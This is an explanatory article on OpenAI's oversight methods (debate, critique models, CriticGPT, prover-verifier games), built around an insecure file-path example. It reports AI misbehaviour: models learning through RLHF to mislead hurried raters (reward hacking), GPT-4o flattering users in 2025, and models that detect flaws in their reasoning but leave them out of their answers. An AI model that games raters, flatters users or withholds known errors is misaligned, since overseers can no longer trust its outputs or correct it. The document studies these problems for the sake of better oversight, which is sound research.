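# OpenAI's critique models and prover-verifier games as successors to AI safety via debate

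## What problem were debate, critics and prover-verifier games built to solve?

Debate, critique models and prover-verifier games are methods for training AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge by themselves. OpenAI published all three between 2018 and 2024. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. A critique model, or critic, writes down what is wrong with an answer to a question. In a prover-verifier game, a large model learns to write solutions that a much smaller model can check. All three methods respond to a weakness in the standard way of training chatbots.

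### Training on human ratings

That standard way is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF: training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. It starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text, and usually from some further training on example answers. Then:

1. The model writes several responses to the same request, and people rate them or say which they prefer.
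2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings.
3. The first model writes many more responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

Step 3 needs far more ratings than people could give, so a reward model supplies them. People only have to recognize good work, which is typically faster and easier than producing it (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). But the reward model learns only from what the raters notice.

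In an example from the same paper, a user asks ChatGPT for a short Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's function converts the path to its full form and checks whether the result starts with "/safedir". This check wrongly accepts "/safedir_backup/keys.txt", which is in a different folder. It also accepts a symbolic link, which is an entry inside /safedir that points somewhere else. The code still looks right, and it does block the best-known attack, a request for "/safedir/../etc/passwd". The two dots mean "go up one folder", so the conversion turns that path into "/etc/passwd", which the check refuses.

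A tired reviewer might try one file inside the folder and one outside it, see the right behavior both times, and approve the code. Some evidence suggests such reviewers are common. The file task comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites later work that similarly found that developers over-trust generated code and skip critical review.

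In RLHF, the approval becomes training data. One careless approval does little harm, since other raters' verdicts on similar code can outweigh it. But if most raters miss the same flaw, the reward model learns to score this kind of test highly, and training makes the language model more likely to write it. OpenAI warned in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that models may learn to give outputs that look good but contain errors people systematically fail to notice.

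*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. R* is what the developers want, here a function that really keeps outsiders out. R^human is the rating a person with limited time gives. R^train is the reward model's imitation of that rating. Training raises R^train, and R* rises with it only to the extent that the two agree. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

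Wen and colleagues tried to observe this with real reviewers. For their programming task, they first watched people check code and found that reviewers wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate a hurried reviewer's check, they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Student programmers then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The share of programs the students approved was 14.3 percentage points higher after the model was trained than before, but the share that were correct barely changed.

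The reliability of these results is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it often cut the model's inputs short. The problem was worst in a second task, which involved answering questions about a long story. In 86 to 88% of examples, the model saw too little of the story to settle the question, and the reward model saw none of it. A model can't learn to answer correctly under those conditions, so it is not very surprising if it learns to be persuasive. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll fixed these faults and re-ran one setting with a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

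The programming task had a milder version of the fault, which affected about a third of the prompts. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Fluri and his co-authors write that they would be somewhat surprised if the fault explained most of the effect in that task. The original team replied on the same page that short inputs are common in practice and that they left out the story deliberately, to imitate raters with no time to read it.

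So the size of the effect is unsettled. The incentive is not, and both sides accept it. It has also caused trouble in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model GPT-4o using, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) the company judged that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. (These were ordinary users, of course, and paid raters with instructions may do better.)

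### Scalable oversight and its assumptions

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI outputs they could not judge reliably alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition about making effective use of limited human oversight, and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. The first concerns limits on people's time, and the second concerns limits on their ability. The file function involves both, since the tired reviewer might well have thought of /safedir_backup with another hour, while a reviewer who has never heard of symbolic links would not have found the hole involving them even with a week.

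The proposals for helping such a reviewer assume that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state this assumption explicitly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, treat much the same idea as the central hypothesis behind both critiques and debate. The assumption can fail when the answer to a hard question is a bare "yes", because checking it may take as much work as answering from scratch. Leike and colleagues reply that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, which gives them something to check.

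Some recent evidence from code security supports the assumption. *Broken by Default* (2026) used 89 programs that language models had written and that a formal proof tool had shown to be vulnerable. Asked to check their own programs for security holes, the models recognized 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. That is suggestive, but every program in the test was vulnerable, so the experiment did not measure false alarms, and a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%.

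Critics and debate also depend on checking a flaw someone has pointed out being easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives bugs in code as an example, and the file function is one such case. To find its bug, the reviewer has to think of a neighboring folder with a similar name, but once someone has pointed the bug out, the reviewer can check it by typing one path and seeing that the file opens.

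### The debate game

A claimed flaw can itself be wrong, though, and the reviewer may not be able to see that either. Somebody would have to point out the flaw in the claimed flaw, and that objection might have a flaw of its own. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, took this regress and made a game of it. The simplest version has five rules:

1. Both agents receive a question, q.
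2. Each agent states an answer, a₀ or a₁. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, s₀, s₁ and so on, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent maximizes its own probability of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in plain language, such as to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing. The agents improve through self-play, playing each other repeatedly, as the strongest Go programs did. A reward model can stand in for the judge in most games, which saves human time. The agents need to argue only during training. Afterward, a user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2.

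Both agents may choose the true answer, unlike in a courtroom or a school debate, where somebody often has to defend the wrong side. Irving and colleagues hope that both will, because their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, they expect honesty to win at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither agent could do better by changing its strategy alone. Both agents would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds for a given kind of question and judge is an empirical matter.

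Suppose the question is whether the file function refuses every file outside /safedir. One agent, which the paper calls Alice, answers yes, and the other, Bob, answers no. Alice correctly shows that the function refuses the attack that uses two dots, which is what reassured the tired reviewer. Bob replies that the function will open /safedir_backup/keys.txt, because that path begins with the same eight characters as the permitted folder. Alice can't plausibly deny this, because the judge can compare the eight characters. She might object that no folder of that name exists on this machine. Bob answers that the request was to block everything outside /safedir, and that anyone able to create a folder next to it can get around the test. Alice has no further reply, so Bob wins. Over many such games, training pushes Alice to answer "no" in the first place.

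If the code compared whole folder names instead of characters, Bob could still make the same accusation, and a reviewer who heard only from him might reject a sound function. In debate, Alice can reply by showing that "safedir_backup" no longer matches "safedir".

The judge had to understand very little of the program in either game. A debate follows a single line of argument down to a point small enough to check, and an agent that switches answers along the way loses. Irving and colleagues also offer an analogy from complexity theory, which suggests that debate with perfect play could settle questions far beyond what the judge could check alone.

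Perfect play and a sensible judge are strong assumptions. When OpenAI announced its paper *AI safety via debate* (2018), it conceded that people might be poor judges who believe whatever they want, and that nothing guarantees self-play will arrive at correct statements. Language models were also too weak then to argue in words, so the paper's only machine experiment had agents reveal pixels of handwritten digits to an image classifier.

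### Consultancy and recursive reward modeling

Testing whether an opponent in a debate helps the judge requires a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a comparison, called consultancy. The judge faces a question with two possible answers and talks to a single adviser, the consultant. A coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the right answer or the wrong one. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge sees the same amount of argument in both setups. In the file example, half of all judges would hear Alice insist that the function is safe, without Bob there to argue against her.

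Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a person has to judge a single source that may be unreliable, but the consultant tries to deceive the judge half the time, whereas an ordinary model may be right much more often and may have no tendency to mislead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

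In November 2018, Leike and colleagues, then mostly at DeepMind, proposed a different way to help the judge, called recursive reward modeling (RRM). It trains assistants that help people evaluate another model, then uses such assistants to help train further ones. The first agent, A₁, learns from unaided human feedback on a task people can judge. After that, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps people evaluate the work of agent Aₖ. Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading thousands of whole novels to rate them is impractical, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. For the file function, an assistant might suggest awkward paths to try, or explain what the test on the path actually compares.

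Each assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate, or the procedure cannot start. Together, the assistants also have to evaluate every aspect that matters, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assessed. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by early assistants grow into large ones later. Unlike debate, recursive reward modeling (RRM) does not require an opponent. An assistant can be a critic, but it can also be a summarizer. When OpenAI announced its first critique models in 2022, it named debate and RRM as the start of this part of its alignment strategy.

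### Timeline

- 3 May 2018: OpenAI proposes debate.
- 13 June 2022: OpenAI publishes its self-critiquing models, which write critiques of summaries to help people find flaws.
- 27 June 2024: OpenAI presents CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).
- 17 July 2024: OpenAI publishes its prover-verifier experiments on grade-school math, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

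## What did OpenAI's 2022 self-critiquing models do, and what did they fail to say?

OpenAI's first critique models read a short story, an encyclopedia article or a news item, summarized some aspect of it, and then wrote down something wrong with their own summary. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether these critiques would help people judge the summaries, and whether a model that can tell a summary is bad can also explain why. The critiques did help people, but the models were better at detecting bad summaries than at explaining what was wrong with them. Researchers have since found a similar shortfall in much stronger models.

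### One model, several linked tasks

In the paper's example, the narrator of a story describes a quiet king who gives no orders and does all the work himself. In the last line, the king turns out to be Minecraft Steve, a video game character. The request is to summarize the story's setting, and the table uses one summary to illustrate the five main tasks.

| Task | The model receives | The model writes | In the example |
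|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | a question | an answer | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom |
| Critiqueability | a question and an answer | yes or no: does the answer contain a flaw? | Yes |
| Critique | a question and an answer | one flaw, in words | The summary leaves out that the setting is a video game |
| Helpfulness | a question, an answer and a critique | yes or no: does the critique point out a real shortcoming? | Yes |
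| Refinement | a question, an answer and a critique | a better answer | The same summary, with the kingdom now in Minecraft |

In a variant of the last task, called direct refinement, the model rewrites the answer without seeing a critique. Comparing the two kinds of rewriting shows whether the critique helped.

The models learned these tasks by imitating people. OpenAI paid contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, to do each task by hand, and trained the models to predict what the labelers wrote. This took three rounds:

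1. Labelers wrote questions about a passage and answered them. A model learned to answer.
2. Labelers listed the flaws in that model's answers and corrected them. If a labeler listed no flaws, the answer counted as flawless. A new model learned to answer, critique and refine.
3. Labelers marked which of the new model's critiques were helpful, and the final models learned from the data of all three rounds.

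By the end, the training data for summaries held about 6,200 answers, 15,300 critiques and 41,700 judgments of helpfulness.

For the yes-or-no tasks, Saunders and colleagues used the model's probabilities instead of its one-word answer. The critiqueability score is Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]), so a score of 0.9 means the model puts nine times as much probability on "yes, there is a flaw" as on "no". The helpfulness score is calculated the same way. These scores matter because the critic always produces a critique, even of a perfect answer. In one randomly chosen sample, it wrote five comments on a single wrong word. The comment that "principals" should be "principles" had a helpfulness score of 0.70, while a suggestion to add another "l" got 0.13.

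A single model wrote both the answers and the critiques. If a small critic had reviewed a large model's summaries and missed a flaw, it might simply have been too weak to see it. When the same model does both, Saunders and colleagues expect the critic to "know about" any mistake that the answering model "knows about", meaning that the information is somewhere in the model and can affect what it writes. If the critic still misses the flaw, lack of capability is a much less likely explanation.

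### Did the critiques help people?

To test the critic, Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary of a fairly long text. Half of the labelers worked alone. The others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by helpfulness score, and could adopt one by clicking a button. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from the same people deliberately including a serious flaw that was hard to spot.

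Labelers with help listed about 50% more flaws. On the model's own summaries, they found at least one flaw 78% of the time, against 54% for labelers without help, and their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They did not take noticeably longer. In an earlier run, labelers spent a little over six minutes per summary whether they saw eight critiques or none, but listed 1.31 flaws instead of 0.74. (Four critiques gave 1.06.)

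A longer list is not necessarily better, because labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted and might have been clicking on whatever the model suggested. The deliberately misleading summaries help test this, since each summary's writer had recorded the planted flaw. Labelers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

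The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the labelers' other critiques were valid. The valid share was about the same with help (71%) as without (73%), which is reassuring about the labelers' standards. But labelers with help wrote more critiques overall. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4. If somebody used these critiques to grade summaries, some of the extra penalties would be undeserved.

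The extra flaws labelers found included major and critical ones, but the largest increase was in minor complaints, mostly about something the summary had left out, as in the Minecraft example. Human critiques were still substantially more helpful than the model's.

RLHF often needs labelers to judge which of two answers is better rather than find flaws in one, and Saunders and colleagues first tried to help with that comparison. They treated the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the truth and checked whether critiques brought a single labeler closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from the model's critiques was within the noise. The team then switched to flaw-finding, partly because they expected it to be the easiest place to see an effect. So the positive result is about finding flaws, and they did not test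 whether finding more flaws leads to better training data.

Two features of the task make the results harder to interpret. Summaries are easy enough to judge in about ten minutes that help can make little difference, and a method that works on an easy task may fail on a hard one. There is also no objective test of whether a summary is good, so a persuasive complaint about a good summary can look just like a fair complaint about a bad one. Labelers agreed with each other only about 75% of the time when they compared answers or critiques.

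### Do critics keep up as models improve?

A model can find flaws in its own summary because recognizing a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. For example, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that models often write faulty steps in a logical proof and then reject the same steps when shown them alone.

But better models also make subtler mistakes, so critics might not improve fast enough to catch them. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different capability. Labelers found no flaws in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in more than 30% of the strongest model's. Even among summaries with known flaws, those by stronger models were harder to critique. Stronger models were still more likely to write a helpful critique of their own flawed summaries, so their skill at critiquing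 had improved faster than their summaries had become hard to critique.

Saunders and colleagues found this trend less clear on the artificial tasks they also tried, and they had no strong reason to think it fundamental. Because their models only imitated people, they did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, and the models were unlikely to produce a critique that no labeler would have thought of. The 2022 experiment did not test a critic against a model that RLHF had pushed toward flaws its reviewers miss.

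The strongest models could also use critiques to improve their own summaries. They did best when they wrote eight critiques, picked the one with the highest helpfulness score and rewrote the summary to address it. With a randomly chosen critique, they did no better than with direct refinement, which means rewriting the summary without a critique. The smallest models gained nothing from either method. Using about the same amount of compute, a model could instead write eight new summaries and keep the one with the lowest critiqueability score, which worked about as well. Picking the best of eight direct refinements may have worked even better.

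*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a later comparison on mathematics problems, likewise found that small models do better by sampling repeatedly than by criticizing their own work with the same amount of computation. It did not test larger models, and a math answer is a single value, so a critique has only one thing to change. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a much larger model to judge its own mathematical proofs, and its proofs improved substantially over several rounds of revision. Self-criticism seems to help when the model is a good judge of its own work, and the 2022 paper found roughly the same.

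### Measuring what the model leaves out

A critic may miss a flaw because the model has no inkling of it, or because the model can detect it but does not put it into words. To separate these cases, Saunders and colleagues measured three abilities on a single scale:

- **Generator (G):** the model writes one answer. G is the average quality of such answers.
- **Discriminator (D):** the model writes two answers and keeps the one with the lower critiqueability score. D is the average quality of the answers it keeps.
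- **Critique (C):** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person checks whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and keeps the answer with the less severe flaw. C is the average quality of the answers the person keeps.

In an invented example, half of a model's summaries are flawless, so G is 50%. Out of 100 pairs, about 25 contain two flawless summaries, 25 contain two flawed ones, and 50 contain one of each. The choice matters only in those 50, so a perfect chooser would end up with a flawless summary 75% of the time. If choosing by critiqueability score yields the flawless summary in 80% of the mixed pairs, D is 25 + 40 = 65%. If a person using the critiques chooses it in only 60% of them, C is 25 + 30 = 55%. The discriminator-critique gap is D minus C, or 10 percentage points.

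Because both answers in a pair respond to the same question, the discriminator can't improve its score by detecting which questions are harder. It could if it were scored on how often it classifies answers correctly.

On summaries, the gap was positive and stayed about the same size as models became more capable. Showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one raised C, but C still seemed to fall short of D. When OpenAI announced the results, it called reducing the gap an important priority for its alignment research.

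Results were mixed on the artificial tasks, where a program with the right answers did the checking instead of a person. The gap was positive for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. A critique in this task names a clause that fails. The gap was negative for six-digit addition and for RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short texts.

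A negative gap means that critiques picked better answers than the model's own yes-or-no score did. This can happen because somebody checks each critique. For example, a model asked to add 505,579 and 900,050 might answer 1,505,629. A critique of that answer has to name a wrong digit and give the right one, in this case by changing the first 5 to a 4. The checker throws out the critic's wrong guesses and gives full credit for right ones. Nobody checks the critiqueability score in this way. Saunders and colleagues regard this as a real advantage of having a person involved, and expect it to shrink as models get better.

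A positive gap also doesn't prove that the model has detected a specific flaw that it doesn't report, because the discriminator may be using clues that have little to do with the content. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognize a particular labeler's writing style and predict flaws because that labeler's summaries tend to have them. Its score would then be right more often than chance, but the critic would have no flaw to report.

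### Why unexplained flaws undermine oversight by argument

The reason a model doesn't mention a flaw makes little difference to a person relying on its critiques. Suppose a model gives a high critiqueability score to the file function that was supposed to block everything outside /safedir, but its critique mentions only a variable's name. The reviewer finds this trivial and approves the code, and training rewards the model for writing more code like it.

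An opponent would not necessarily help. In debate, Bob beats Alice by naming /safedir_backup/keys.txt, which the judge can check. If he can say only that the function looks unsafe, Alice can fairly ask for an example. Alice may have the same information as Bob, since in self-play both debaters are the same model, but the game gives her no reason to volunteer it.

Saunders and colleagues object to skipping the argument and training directly on the discriminator's score, because the discriminator learned from people's labels and so may share their blind spots. If nobody knows about some common type of security hole, people will label vulnerable code as safe, and the discriminator will learn to do the same. A critic could still describe the hole, and a person could then confirm it. A discriminator trained on flawed labels might even learn to give misleading answers higher scores.

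They also concede that people may be unable to explain some of what they know. People can tell a cat from a dog at a glance without being able to say how. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of human judgment is like this. They compared models trained directly on people's choices, such as which code changes a project accepted, with models that could use only programs and criteria stated in words. The stated criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable part of people's preferences in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review.

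These are preferences rather than errors, and Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the remainder is all tacit knowledge. Still, judging by the figures, critics seem to have more room to succeed at code than at fiction. They also found that preference models lost more of the unstated part as they put more emphasis on stated criteria. Training against critiques alone could have a similar effect.

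### What later measurements found

OpenAI returned to the gap in 2024, during its work on CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to recognize code into which a person had deliberately inserted a bug. They looked at the 10% of cases where their largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the bug in about 54% of these cases, though they should have done badly if the discriminator captured all of the model's knowledge. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract a model's knowledge, and left the gap to future work. This is also a problem for the 2022 measure, since a small gap might mean only that the discriminator was poor.

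Another approach is to look inside the model. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether its solution to a math problem was wrong. They measured how often the classifier rated a wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a small model with 3 billion parameters, the classifier scored 0.95, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.67. The model rated its confidence in its wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5 on average, only slightly below the 4.87 it gave the right ones. The signal was weaker in four other models tested on fresh problems, with scores from 0.72 to 0.85.

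So these models contained information about their errors that they did not report. But that information may have indicated only that something was wrong, not what, which would give a critic very little to write down. When Yuan and colleagues asked for a second attempt at only the wrong answers, accuracy rose by just one percentage point.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also addressed the lack of an answer key. In *FindTheFlaws*, they published long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with the errors marked by experts. Such annotations matter because many tests grade a critic only on its verdict. *RealCritic* (2025) pointed out that under such grading, a worthless critique counts as good whenever its verdict happens to be right. The same caution applies to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), in which a stronger model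 agreed with critics' verdicts 88 to 96% of the time, even when the critic was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

The closest current measurement of the gap is *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which scores both the verdict and the reasons. Models had to decide whether each of 888 university-level proofs was valid and explain why. Other models had written the proofs, and experts had checked them line by line. A separate model compared each explanation with the experts' notes, and agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. Across 11 models, the share of invalid proofs judged correctly was on average 12.3 percentage points lower when the reasons also had to be right.

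| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons | Difference (points) | Valid proofs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 18.2 | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 14.8 | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 9.9 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 2.9 | 3.6% |

Some of this gap is probably due to luck rather than to knowledge that the models could not express. GPT-5.5 also rejected 21% of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error. It presumably rejected some invalid proofs for equally trivial reasons and was right by luck. That could explain much of its gap. Gemini's gap is harder to explain this way because it is larger than Gemini's rate of false alarms. The test also differs from the 2022 one because the verdict and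 the reasons come from a single response. Still, the figures show that the leading models of mid-2026 often reject a bad proof without correctly explaining what is wrong with it.

Training can narrow the shortfall. Shao and colleagues noticed that a model rewarded only for giving a flawed proof the right score can earn the full reward even if it invents the flaws. They trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and made its verdict part of the reward. The average quality of the explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the scores stayed just as accurate. The model that supplied the reward also graded the explanations, so some of the gain may be reward hacking. Kong and colleagues trained a proof checker in a similar way and graded it against experts' verdicts. Rewarding its reasons as well as its verdicts raised its detection of invalid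 proofs from 67.3% to 72.1%, although the test had only 94 proofs.

Both projects used reinforcement learning, which the 2022 critics lacked. *Critique-RL* (2025) also used it, training a critic first to detect errors and then to give useful suggestions. In one of its examples, the critic could spot the error after the first stage but offered a constructive suggestion only after the second.

None of this helps when a model can explain a flaw but leaves it out. Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes such omissions visible. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven of them on requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise. In 27% of the cases where the reasoning identified the faulty premise, the final answer did not mention it, and for one class of error the figure was 73%. Those models had already stated the problem in their reasoning, so they needed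 training that rewards telling the user about it.

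## How was CriticGPT trained, and does it help people find bugs?

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that reads a programming request and ChatGPT's answer, then writes comments on errors in the code. McAleese and colleagues trained it at OpenAI in 2024. It helps people find bugs, and reviewers who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. But it also reports bugs that don't exist, and the team did not test whether its help leads to a better coding model. A later OpenAI code-review tool, part of the company's coding agent Codex, checks far more code. Its developers let it miss some bugs so that programmers would keep using it.

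The 2022 critics learned by imitating labelers' critiques, while CriticGPT learned through RLHF from people's ratings of its own critiques. Rating critiques raises the same problem as rating programs, because a rater who can't see what is wrong with a program may not be able to see what is wrong with a critique of it either.

### Planting bugs

McAleese and colleagues got around this by having people break the code first, which they call tampering. The people were contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, and they worked in four steps:

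1. The contractor takes a Python answer that ChatGPT has written and edits it to insert a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug in writing, as if they had caught it in someone else's code.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code three times. If the critic finds the bug every time, the contractor tries a trickier one.
4. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug.

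In the paper's example, a user asks for a function that makes a list of n empty lists. ChatGPT's version creates n separate lists, while the contractor's altered version repeats one list n times. The results look identical on screen, but in the altered version, adding an item to one list adds it to all of them, because they are the same list.

OpenAI did not strictly enforce the rule in step 3, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to spot. The team also replaced the critic twice during the months of data collection, so contractors had to get many bugs past plain ChatGPT and many others past an early CriticGPT.

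Planting a bug helps raters grade critiques. Suppose a critique of the /safedir function complains that it opens files for reading only, but doesn't mention that it accepts /safedir_backup. The critique will look complete to a rater who hasn't noticed this hole, but a rater who planted it would know to check whether the critique mentions it.

Contractors agreed much more on whether a critique had caught the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick (a small, unhelpful complaint). They often disagreed about which of two critiques of an ordinary ChatGPT answer was better, and agreed more when they had a known bug to refer to. Planting a bug also guarantees that there is something to find, whereas many ordinary answers have no serious flaw.

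McAleese and colleagues trained critics without the tampered code. GPT-4, standing in for the human raters, judged that these critics did far worse, even on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. This is probably because the reward model learns little from raters who disagree with one another.

The drawback of training on bugs planted by people is that they differ from a model's own mistakes. The contractors' bugs were more severe on average and harder to spot than the ones raters had already caught in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT also learned not to mention many types of error that contractors rarely planted. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the bugs instead. The "sneaky" provers in OpenAI's prover-verifier games do something similar with math solutions.

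### Turning ratings into a critic

Contractors scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem. They also rated how good it was overall, following instructions to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise.

The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF. OpenAI fitted a reward model to predict the overall ranking, then trained the critic against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The critic started from the same partly trained model (checkpoint) as ChatGPT and received less further training.

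An overall rating has to balance precision, the share of a critic's claims that are correct, against recall, the share of the real bugs that it mentions. Suppose a program has four bugs. A critique that makes two claims, both correct, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. A critique that makes eight claims and covers all four bugs has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 50%. Throughout the project, McAleese and colleagues found that critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

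PPO pushed the critic toward precision, but on naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of plain ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT had received more training. So the team added a search step that makes the critic write longer critiques.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) relies on the format of the critiques. Each comment begins with a quotation from the code, which the paper calls a highlight. The search forces the critic to keep quoting:

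1. The program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, so the critic has to pick a piece of code and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program inserts the marker again at the end of both, which forces at least one more comment. The critic writes four continuations of each, making eight new critiques.
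4. The program repeats the selection and continuation twice more. This gives 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques in all.
5. From all 28, the program picks the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

The length modifier is a number the developers choose. Suppose critique A has a reward-model score of 1.0 and two highlights, while critique B has a score of 0.4 and five highlights.

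| Length modifier | Critique A | Critique B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | A |
| 0.2 | 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9 | B |

B's three extra highlights lower its reward by 0.6 points, or 0.2 points each, so the program ranks B higher when the modifier is above 0.2. By changing the modifier, the developers can trade precision against recall without retraining anything. They tried settings that gave an average of two, three, four and five highlights, and the standard version of CriticGPT uses the setting that gives four.

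Nobody knows which setting is best for RLHF. To find out, OpenAI would have to collect a separate set of ratings and train a model for each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered far too expensive. They also applied the search to plain ChatGPT. Its critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision, so the search alone doesn't account for CriticGPT's results.

### Did it catch more bugs?

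The human reviewers in the comparison were contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Their median review took about 50 minutes, and they could run the code and look things up in manuals. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. A rate of 50% would mean no preference.

| Comparison | Type of bug | First one preferred |
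|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | Planted | Over 80% |
| CriticGPT against a person | Natural | 63% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | Natural | 63% |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | Natural | 60% |

The result for planted bugs overstates CriticGPT's ability, since it trained on bugs of the same kind. The natural bugs are a fairer test of how well its skill generalizes, but each came from a ChatGPT answer in which an earlier rater had already spotted a clear problem. They therefore exclude the flaws that everyone missed, which do the most damage in RLHF. The planted bugs partly make up for this gap because they were harder for people to find.

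McAleese and colleagues think experienced programmers did so badly with 50 minutes to spend mainly because they wrote fewer comments. They rank unfamiliar software libraries second and the difficulty of the bugs third. If that ranking is right, part of CriticGPT's lead comes from thoroughness, and paying contractors to write longer reviews might narrow it.

Reviewers who had help from CriticGPT started with its comments already filled in. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often added one of their own. Their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They invented more bugs than unaided people but fewer than CriticGPT alone, so they contributed mostly by removing false claims.

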